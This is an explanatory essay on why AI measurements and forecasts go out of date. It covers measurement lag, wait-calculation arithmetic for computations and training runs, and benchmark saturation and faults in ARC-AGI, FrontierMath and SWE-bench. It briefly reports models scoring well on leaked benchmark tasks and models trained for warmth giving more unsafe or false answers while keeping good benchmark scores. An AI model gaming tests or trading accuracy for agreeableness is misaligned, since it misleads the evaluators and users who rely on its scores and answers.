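# Why measurements and forecasts of AI go out of date before they are finished

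## How a measurement goes out of date

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) audited 40 studies of AI systems. One was published three days after it was accepted, yet the newest AI system it tested was already about 287 days old.

The publisher was quick, and nearly all of those 287 days had passed earlier, while the researchers chose a system, tested it, wrote up the result and got it accepted. Anyone who measures or forecasts AI faces some version of this problem, because building a test takes months, running it and publishing the result take more, and companies release new systems in the meantime. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) reports that developers replace a family of AI systems every six to nine months, while a randomised trial takes one to two years from design to publication.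 By the time a trial of today's newest system is published, its developer will probably have replaced that system between one and four times.

This matters because people act on the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may pass useless or harmful rules, but those who wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law takes years. The review itself had trouble keeping pace with AI. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and before the end of the year Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced an interim update in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias see a similar problem outside AI. In a *Science* article summarised by the University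 of Cambridge, they argue that research on the harms of digital technology in general, including social media, moves too slowly for anyone to hold the companies to account.

In this section, an AI model is a trained AI system such as OpenAI's GPT-5, while a forecasting model is a set of equations or a simulation that turns data and assumptions into a prediction. An evaluation is any organised test of what an AI model can do or what effect it has. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Researchers never test an AI model entirely on its own, because it needs software to supply prompts, tools and memory and to set the number of retries. This software is called the harness (Bengio and colleagues call it scaffolding), and changing it can change the score even if the AI model stays the same.

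The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers hold some of these back for months before release, so anyone making a claim about the frontier has to say whether it includes unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company Anthropic now improves its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, while Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. METR attributed the difference to including models that Anthropic had not yet released.

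Finally, measurement lag is the time between the release of the AI model tested and the use of the result. It keeps growing after publication, so a study that people still quote two years later has two more years of lag than when it came out.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a capability grows steadily, with a doubling time of D months. If the tested AI model is at the frontier when it comes out, with capability C, then T months later the frontier is at C × 2^(T/D). The test result then describes a system weaker than the current best by a factor of 2^(T/D).

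With a lag of twelve months and D = 7 months, the exponent is 12/7, or about 1.7, and the factor is about 3.3. With D = 4 months, the exponent is 3 and the factor is 8. Both doubling times are realistic for at least one quantity, the length of task that AI models can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Task length therefore doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every four months between o1 and GPT-5.

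| Measurement lag | Factor if D = 7 months | Factor if D = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 64 |

When progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a measurement further out of date. If progress runs twice as fast, the doubling time D halves and the factor by which the measurement is out of date squares. METR put the speed-up for Anthropic at 1.9 times. If a capability with a seven-month doubling time sped up that much, D would fall to about 3.7 months, and a year-old measurement would be out of date by a factor of 9.6 instead of 3.3. This is only an illustration, because METR measured the speed-up on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae also reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

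The factors from delays at separate stages multiply. With D = 4 months, four months of testing contribute a factor of 2 and eight months of review a factor of 4, which together make the 8 in the table. Cutting the review to four months would halve the total. By the formula, someone who can tolerate a result that is wrong by a factor of F has D × log₂F months to use it. If F is 2, the deadline is one doubling time, either four or seven months, which is too short for an ordinary randomised trial.

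A doubling time requires a quantity that can meaningfully double, and most benchmark scores cannot. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that over most of 2025 the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it rose from about 75% in December 2024 to 85%. The Humanity's Last Exam score doubled more than twice, while the GPQA Diamond score could not have doubled because it had only 25 points left to gain. The AI models were the same generation in both cases, so any doubling time calculated from these percentages would mostly reflect how hard the questions were.

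Task length avoids the problem, because for any task there could be another that takes twice as long. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR timed skilled people on every task instead of joining up the scores from unrelated benchmarks, which let it place a job of a few seconds and a job of eight hours on one scale. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

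The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, a delay puts a measurement behind by a number of points rather than by a factor. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) found that AI models in the median academic paper were already 10.45 ECI points below the best publicly available model when they were tested, which would be roughly two doublings, or a factor of about four. Among papers that state when they ran their tests, the gap was 3.52 points, or a factor of about 1.6. The smaller figure is more reliable because the larger one relies on guessed test dates.

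The doubling time also applies only to the quantity that was measured. Naam mainly objects that people take it from benchmarks and apply it to real work. He calculates, from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, that AI models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, where extrapolations from METR's scale predict hours. He adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations did. Some of the gap comes from definitions, because METR's times come from generally skilled people and a specialist may be up to ten times faster. The OpenAI figure also includes Naam's own adjustments. But if he is even roughly right, a finding about everyday work goes out of date more slowly than the table suggests. With a doubling time of 14 months, a year's lag would put the finding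 off by a factor of only 1.8.

### Four ways of going out of date

The formula applies only when a newer AI model overtakes the one tested. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and the later GPT-5 scored 74.9%, according to figures Iacono collected from OpenAI. Part of the rise may come from changes in the harness. Still, once GPT-5 appeared, a careful paper on GPT-4o's programming would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's models. Running the test again is a simple but expensive remedy.

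Repeating a measurement achieves little once the test has too few tasks that are hard enough. To find an AI model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and Lee reports that its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the two ends of that interval are about 15 months of progress apart. A benchmark is saturated when the best AI models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release. The doubling time roughly explains this. If the hardest tasks in a new test are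 eight times as long as anything the best AI model can do, AI models will be able to do them after three doublings, which take 21 months with D = 7 and 12 months with D = 4. Each month that the builders spend writing and checking tasks leaves one month less in which the test is useful.

A measurement can also go out of date because its comparison group is disappearing. To learn how AI affects people's work, an experimenter needs people who work without it. When METR (2026) repeated a trial with software developers, a growing share declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. The missing developers and tasks were probably those for which AI helps most, so the experiment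 would tend to understate AI's effect even though the tools were up to date. Testing an even newer model would make that problem worse.

Finally, people may redefine the thing to be measured. Sarma and colleagues compare two answers from one large survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put such machines to work. Newspapers may report either date as the arrival of "artificial general intelligence". If the usual meaning of that phrase shifts from one definition to the other, a forecast will be off by 69 years even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. Product names cause a smaller version of the same problem. "ChatGPT" refers to whatever OpenAI runs under that name that week, so two studies of ChatGPT a year apart may have tested quite different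 AI models.

### Old results and false ones

An old result may have been correct for one AI model, in one harness, at one date, and mislead only through what people later infer from it. A false result was already wrong when it appeared. For example, if a benchmark's questions have leaked into an AI model's training data, the score comes out too high, and testing the newest model would not have prevented that.

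Iacono compares two ways of reporting the same result. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" is a dated observation, so if it was true, it stays true. "Large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about a changing population, and the next release may make it false. He therefore distinguishes the age of the AI model in a study from what he calls "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion still has support after AI models and the tools around them have changed. A ranking of AI models has little claim currency after one big release, while a finding about how students come to trust a chatbot may keep it for years, though even that depends somewhat on what the chatbot could do.

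Findings about past interventions are the clearest examples of results that are old but still true. In METR's first trial with software developers, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR now believes that AI tools speed developers up more than they did then. It has no reason to withdraw the first result, which still describes how the tools of early 2025 affected those developers and is needed as a baseline for measuring how much has changed since.

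A finding about a mechanism can last too, if the mechanism does not depend on how capable the AI model is. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained AI models further to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Those percentages apply only to the models in that experiment, but it may well remain true of later models that training for a pleasant manner can damage accuracy and that ordinary benchmarks can miss the damage. Researchers still need to check this, and Iacono advises retesting a few of the cases most likely to change the conclusion, which takes much less work than a full repeat.

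A finding that an AI model can prove a theorem or break into a test network stays true after later releases, but a claim that no AI model can do it holds only until one does. Its author may hear of that late.

Iacono points out that even a 20-day-old benchmark result can mislead if the researchers did not report their harness, or wrote "AI" when they had tested one product, and that a 500-day-old study may still be the best authority on the intervention it examined.

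## Computations that finish sooner if they start later

Some computations take so long that a researcher can finish them sooner by waiting to buy a faster machine. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) calculates which ones these are. It takes Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, and it assumes that the researcher has a fixed budget, buys one machine and keeps it until the job is done.

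### When waiting pays

Suppose a job needs W months on today's machine, and speed doubles every D months. After a wait of s months, a new machine is 2^(s/D) times as fast as today's, and the run itself takes W × 2^(−s/D) months. Counting from today, the answer arrives after

s + W × 2^(−s/D) months.

Each month of waiting delays the start by a month and shortens the computation by a fraction of about ln 2/D, which is 3.9% when D is 18 months. That saves about 0.8 months on a 20-month job, which is less than the month of waiting, but about 1.5 months on a 40-month job. The two effects balance when W = D/ln 2, or 26 months, so a shorter job finishes soonest if it starts now.

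If a job would take more than 26 months on today's machine, the researcher should wait until a new machine could do it in 26. Each month of waiting shortens the job by less than the one before, and once the job is down to 26 months, waiting another month would shorten it by only about a month. The best wait is therefore D × log₂(W × ln 2/D) months, where W is the job's length in months on today's machine and D is the number of months computer speed takes to double (here 18). The run that follows lasts 26 months, however large the job was.

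| Job on today's machine | Best wait | Finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | none | month 20 | none |
| 40 months | 11 months | month 37 | 3 months |
| 60 months | 22 months | month 48 | 12 months |
| 120 months | 40 months | month 66 | 54 months |

As Gottbrath and colleagues point out, someone with the 40-month job could also take two years off, buy a computer then, and finish at about the same time as someone who had started at once. But waiting saves little time on jobs that are only somewhat over the limit. Even with perfect timing, the 40-month job finishes less than three months earlier.

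Frenkel (2012), in *Simulations*, reached the same figure of 26 months by imagining a race between a group that starts at once and a group that waits for a faster computer. He advised people who simulate molecules not to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. Hardware did improve at about this pace. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a specialised parallel computer for studying stars. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after the builders finished it, and a new machine with only 16 processors could have matched it.

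The same arithmetic applies to spaceships. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, used a "wait calculation" to work out when travellers to Barnard's Star, about six light years away, should leave to avoid being overtaken by a faster ship. According to Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Kennedy assumed that top speeds grow by 1.4% a year and put the earliest possible arrival 712 years after 2006. Heller estimated growth of 4.72% a year from two centuries of trains, planes and rockets. Whether to wait depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. By the formula, waiting leads to an earlier arrival on trips longer than 72 years at Kennedy's rate and longer than about 22 years at Heller's.

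### How long a training run should last

Training a large AI model is also a long computation on machines that keep improving. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the argument to it for Epoch AI. Their developer has a deadline T and chooses the starting date S that yields the most computation per dollar by then. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grows as e^(gt), a run from S to T performs an amount of computation proportional to

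e^(gS) × (T − S).

A later start raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the product is largest when T − S = 1/g. Since g = ln 2/D, this equals D/ln 2, the same result as Gottbrath and colleagues'. A developer who trains for longer than that could get a larger product by starting later and finishing on the same day.

Considering hardware alone, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 a year, a doubling time of about two and a half years, which made the longest sensible run 3.6 years. But a developer who waits also gets better algorithms, and the growth rates add up. An older study had found that training became 44 times as efficient over seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. Including that rate shortens the longest sensible run to 1/(0.281 + 0.541) years, or about 15 months. Training budgets were growing faster still, at 1.03 a year, and including all three rates shortens it to six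 and a half months.

Epoch AI later updated these figures and now estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year and hardware by a factor of 1.35, which gives a bound of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2. The main estimate leaves out growing budgets because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips during a run. Epoch also found that training times for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they would reach the bound around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want larger runs will need more chips, because training for longer won't help.

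The figure for algorithms is the least certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60 a year. At a factor of 60, with Epoch's figure for hardware, the bound would be only 2.7 months.

Developers don't seem to plan this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a project mentored by Epoch's researchers, tested the theory on 95 training runs. The longest had lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the bound, 5.4 months by then. But the average run used a chip that was 2.54 years out of date, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. Longer runs also didn't tend to use less cost-efficient hardware, as they would if developers were trading hardware efficiency for longer runs. New chips come out only every one or two years, so for most runs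 a short delay would bring no better chip. Companies can also reuse their chips after the run, while Epoch's calculation assumes they are bought for a single run.

In a later comment that now opens that analysis, someone at Epoch says that developers mostly weigh the improvement from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The commenter still expects a limit of about a year to hold roughly. That seems reasonable, but the limit would then hold largely for commercial reasons, and the runs observed so far are weak evidence for the calculation.

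### If progress stops, or depends on someone starting

Waiting saves time only if machines keep improving. Frenkel notes that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If machines stopped improving today, a researcher who delayed the 40-month job by 11 months would finish at month 51. Waiting therefore risks losing 11 months to gain less than three, so on average it saves time only if the chance of continued progress is above 80%. A researcher who notices the stall early can reduce the loss by starting then, but waiting is still a poor bet when Moore's law is close to failing.

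In AI, progress may also depend on the people who are thinking of waiting. An astronomer who puts off buying a computer has no effect on the chip industry. But in the forecasting model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much computing power developers spend on experiments. One developer could wait for the others' discoveries, but if they all waited, nobody would run the experiments that produce better algorithms. (This assumes that computing power is the bottleneck, and not the number of researchers.)

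People also learn by starting. One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* applies the argument to ordinary projects with AI. Its author spent much of a decade building games that teach business skills, then found that prompts to an AI model could do a huge amount of what had needed elaborate custom software. He says his team could have waited, but that he could never have got an AI model to help build such a game without those years of practice.

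AI developers deal with this by doing most of their computing before the final run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) describes experiments at various scales, tests of which ideas work, and whole AI models that companies train but never release. A developer who delays the final run can do this work in the meantime, so the choice is rarely between training and sitting idle.

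### If the job can move to a new machine

Gottbrath and colleagues assume that the researcher uses one machine for the whole job. If the researcher instead rents computing power for a fixed monthly sum and always moves the job to the newest hardware, the 40-month job, started today, finishes after D × log₂(1 + W × ln 2/D) months, which is about 24. That is 13 months sooner than with the best possible wait, so the researcher has no reason to delay.

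Sevilla and colleagues found something similar for training runs. If a developer can spend a growing budget on new chips during the run, budget growth is no longer a reason to start late, and the bound returns to the 3.6 years that hardware alone implies. Better algorithms shorten it again if the developer has to choose the training method at the start. Epoch added this case in May 2026, with a bound of 10.2 months. How strictly that bound applies depends on whether new methods have to wait for the next run. *GATE* (2025), a forecasting model of AI automation, points out that software gains apply to all existing computers, while hardware gains apply only to new ones. A developer who can change the method midway could therefore benefit without buying new chips.

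OpenAI Five, an AI model that learned the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI trained it over ten months, while the team kept improving the method and the game's publisher kept changing the game. To avoid restarting, the team developed "surgery", which transfers a model's skill to a changed network or a new version of the game. They used it more than twenty times, including for a switch to a new version eight days before the match with the champions, too late to train a new model from scratch. They roughly estimated that restarting after each major change would have taken 40 months.

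Afterwards the team trained a second AI model from scratch with the final method and the final version of the game. It needed about a fifth of the computation and won more than 98% of its games against the first. The long run would have been a waste if the team had known the final setup in advance, but Berner and colleagues point out that they learned it only through that run. Their case supports starting early and upgrading along the way, although the upgraded first model needed more computation and stopped improving at a lower level.

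A reader's comment on *The longest training run* gives an example from biology. A rival to the Human Genome Project started later with a faster sequencing method. The Human Genome Project switched to that method midway, and both finished first drafts at about the same time.

### If an early rough answer has value

The formula counts only the date the whole job is finished and gives unfinished work no value. Until about month 32 of the 40-month job, the researcher who starts at once has done more of the work than the one who waits. If somebody has to make a decision in the first two and a half years, the early starter will have more to report.

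How much this matters depends on the job. Half a proof may be worth nothing, but in a simulation that averages many random samples, the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the work, so a quarter of the work gives a rough answer with only twice the final error. The early starter has that answer at month 10. The late starter, who begins in month 11 on a faster machine, has it at about month 18 and the full answer at month 37. Starting at once therefore gives the rough answer almost eight months sooner but the full answer almost three months later. Starting at once is better if the rough answer is worth more than about 27% as much per month as the full one.

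### What carries over to evaluations

The main reason for waiting usually doesn't apply to an evaluation. Gottbrath and colleagues' computation takes less time if it starts later, but a trial that follows people for a year takes a year whenever it starts. AI may speed up the programming and analysis but not the months of observation, so starting six months later delays the result by six months.

Researchers who delay a study can test a newer AI model. Suppose a study takes twelve months and always begins with the newest model available. Its result will be about twelve months old when it comes out, whether the study starts now or in six months. From month 18 onward, the delayed study is the better guide, because the earlier study's result is 18 months old by then. Between months 12 and 18, though, only the study that started at once has produced a result, which is out of date but may still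 be useful.

AI models, like chips, improve in jumps, so waiting makes more sense just before a release than just after one, when a month's delay gains nothing. A researcher who knows that a new model will come out next month can gain a whole generation by waiting a month.

Epoch's version of the problem applies better here, since governments often have to decide by a fixed date. A longer study collects more data, but on an older AI model. Suppose a study's value is proportional to the amount of data and halves each time the frontier doubles in capability. The best length is then D/ln 2 again, which is ten months if capability doubles every seven months and about six if it doubles every four. If the value grows only with the square root of the amount of data, the best lengths fall to about five and three months. These assumptions are crude, and some effects on people take longer than that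 to appear. But the calculation suggests that faster progress should make studies shorter, which is different from making them later.

Researchers can also prepare a study before they choose the AI model. A reader of One Useful Thing objected that researchers can switch to a new AI model during a project and keep their datasets, tests and understanding of the problem, while a spaceship can't change its engine in flight. Switching models midway works well for a set of tasks that a computer scores, but less well for an experiment with people, because it makes it hard to say which model caused the effect.

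Delay can also reduce what a government can do with the answer. Some proposals for regulating AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters and limiting how much computation a training run may use. *The Closing Window* argues that such rules have to tighten as algorithms improve, and that they would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous AI model on a single consumer graphics chip. A government that waited until then for a better study would have lost the option of regulating AI this way.

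## Benchmarks that were solved and replaced, and the index that joins them

A benchmark can take longer to build than AI models take to solve it. François Chollet and his colleagues began the second version of their reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI, in late 2021 and released it in March 2025. A third version came out a year later, after at least half a year of work. About five months after its release, an AI model scored 99.9% on it.

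### Puzzles, harder puzzles and games

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by making every object fall to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

Scores on the first version, from 2019, rose slowly for years and then jumped. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through possible programs. By early 2024 developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, yet the best score was about 34%. A straight line through those two scores would have reached 90% around 2040. Late in 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, an AI model that reasons at length before it answers,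 scored 88% at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle.

The first version also had faults unrelated to newer AI models. In 2020 the competing teams together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by brute force, so nearly half the benchmark may have rewarded computing power more than reasoning. The organisers also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and reported about 10,000 scores to the teams, who could use them to gradually tune their programs to those puzzles.

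The second version kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle, or made each step depend on the one before. Chollet and colleagues tested candidate puzzles on 407 people and kept those that at least two could solve. In May 2025 o3 scored 53% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. The team treats scores under 5% as noise, so the new benchmark could not yet rank the best AI models. The winner of that year's competition reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 reached 91.25%. Competition entries are purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on computing power, so the rise did not come from using more computing power per puzzle, as it had with o3.

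Some of the rise on both versions probably came from practice. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which now runs the benchmark, explains how a developer can have an AI model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions, and train on the successful ones. The foundation suspects that this has happened, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the grids as plain numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI, but the model still used the benchmark's own colour code in its reasoning, in which 3 stands for green. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC-AGI puzzles, which are public, in training, but it does not show how much the practice raised its score.

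The third version replaced puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The hidden games differ in kind from the 25 public ones, so that practice on the public set should help less.

The foundation also changed the scoring. The first two versions counted the puzzles solved. In the third, an AI model's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions people typically take to finish it and a is the number the model takes. A model that completes every level with twice as many actions as people gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The testers end the attempt at that point to save money. Later levels count for more, and a model can earn a small bonus for using fewer actions than people.

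| Version | What the score counts | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | puzzles solved | 20% (2020) | 88% (late 2024) |
| 2 (March 2025) | harder puzzles solved | 3.0% (May 2025) | 91.25% (December 2026) |
| 3 (March 2026) | actions compared with people's | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The three rows share a name, but their scores are on different scales, so an AI model whose score fell from 53% to 3% between versions of the benchmark had not become worse.

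The foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that an average person would score 100%. OpenAI estimates the average tester's score on the public games at 48%.

### Two scores on one day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the same hidden games of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

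The difference lies in what the AI model can remember. In July OpenAI had looked into why its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long records summarised instead of cut, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it generated about a sixth as much text.

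The foundation used a bare harness because it had found that people who knew some of the games could build software that solved those and no others. With one such harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. A score like that mostly measures the work of the harness's builders. OpenAI's two settings differ because they contain no strategy for these games and the company uses them in its ordinary products. The foundation now reports both scores and labels them.

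According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers objected that rival developers have no access to the adapter. That is a good reason to use the standard score when comparing companies. But 99.9% seems the better guide to what Astra can do in use, since few customers would erase its reasoning after every step.

Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard harness. On the standard harness, "none" also beat "low", by 35.2% to 17.5%. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to reason in its visible notes, which that harness keeps.

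Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage did this. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large gain between models tested within a few months of each other.

The foundation had expected AI models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. On the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The foundation now thinks the best AI models play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand it. It does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end, and it is considering tests of open-ended invention for its next benchmark.

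### How long a benchmark lasts

Scores on most benchmarks rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a small increase in capability takes an AI model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

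Suppose a benchmark is useful while the best AI models score between 10% and 90%. The score is 10% when a(C − D) = −ln 9 and 90% when a(C − D) = ln 9. Capability therefore has to grow by 2 ln 9/a, or about 4.4/a units, to cross the useful range. If the frontier gains g units a year, the benchmark's useful life is

4.4 / (a × g) years.

Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier gains 0.55 units a year, on a scale where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. At that rate, for example, a benchmark with a slope of 4, which has a useful range 1.1 units wide, would last two years. They also fitted separate rates for before and after April 2024, 0.35 and 0.69 units a year. The same benchmark would last 3.1 years at the first rate and 1.6 years at the second.

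Scores on the third version of ARC-AGI rose much faster. Between March and September, the best score on the standard harness went from 0.5% to 62.7%. If the curve holds, the best score would rise from 10% to 90% in about four months at that pace. This estimate is rough because scores near zero depend on very few levels.

Making a benchmark harder (raising D) postpones its useful period without lengthening it, and until that period begins every AI model scores close to zero. The delay does give builders more time to finish the benchmark. If the best AI model scores 3% on the first draft of the illustrative benchmark, progress of 0.55 units a year will take the frontier to 90% in about 2.6 years, so a team that spent three years on the details would release a benchmark that was already saturated. Chollet's team spent more than three years on its second version and avoided this, largely because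 AI models barely improved on such puzzles until 2024.

To lengthen the useful period itself, builders have to lower the slope by mixing easy and hard tasks. Fewer tasks are then near the limit of any one AI model's ability, so the benchmark is less precise. The random error in an estimate of capability near the middle of the curve is roughly 2/(a√N) units, where a is the slope and N is the number of tasks. With a slope of 4 and 100 tasks, that is 0.05 units, or about a month of progress. Halving the slope doubles the useful period but also doubles the error, and reversing that increase takes four times as many tasks. Good tasks are expensive, so in practice many benchmarks are precise and short-lived.

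### Wrong answers and old answers

The curve assumes that a perfect AI model would score 100%. If a tenth of the answers in the key are wrong, that model would score about 90%, and progress would seem to stall there.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, had many errors. When Epoch AI launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, with scores rising, Epoch AI published a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 had lasted about 14 months, and researchers had used the faulty version for most of that time. The correction alone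 could hardly explain most of the rise from 5% to 98%, but nobody can say exactly how much came from better AI models and how much from better problems.

OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software repairs, because of its faults. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, describes an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. The company examined the 138 tasks that AI models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct repairs. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that repaired everything correctly might score as little as 84%. GPT-5's score of 74.9% was below that level.

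OpenAI also found that leading AI models had been trained on some of the tasks. A model that has memorized the original repair can pass a faulty test by reproducing exactly what the test requires. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect leaked tasks rather than better programming, and making the tasks harder would not have fixed this.

Some benchmark answers were correct when written but later became wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge. One of them, from 2023, lists "China" as the most populous country, although India has since overtaken it. The researchers picked out the questions whose answers change over time and looked up the current answers automatically. By July 2025, the answer key was outdated for between 24% and 64% of those questions.

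Outdated answer keys penalise AI models for knowing more recent facts. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark, compared with 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2. A comparison between generations will therefore understate the newer model's accuracy.

These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. When people checked a sample of the automatic lookups, they judged about 90% correct. The incorrect lookups could account for a good part of the lowest figure, but not of the highest. Benchmark builders can avoid most of the problem by writing the date into the question, as in "Which country had the most people in January 2020?", so that the answer stays the same.

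Researchers need results for individual questions to find faults of this kind. An average can rise because AI models have improved, because they have seen the questions, or because somebody has corrected the answer key. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls on researchers to publish every answer along with the average, and offers an archive of over 10.7 million answers to more than 160,000 questions. It also reports that by 2023 a popular test of toxic language could no longer distinguish between several versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024.

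### Joining the tests

Each new benchmark starts a new scale, so no single benchmark can measure long-run progress. GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both fail almost everything on FrontierMath, and two recent AI models might both get nearly everything right on a test from 2019. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, joins the scales using AI models that have been tested on more than one benchmark.

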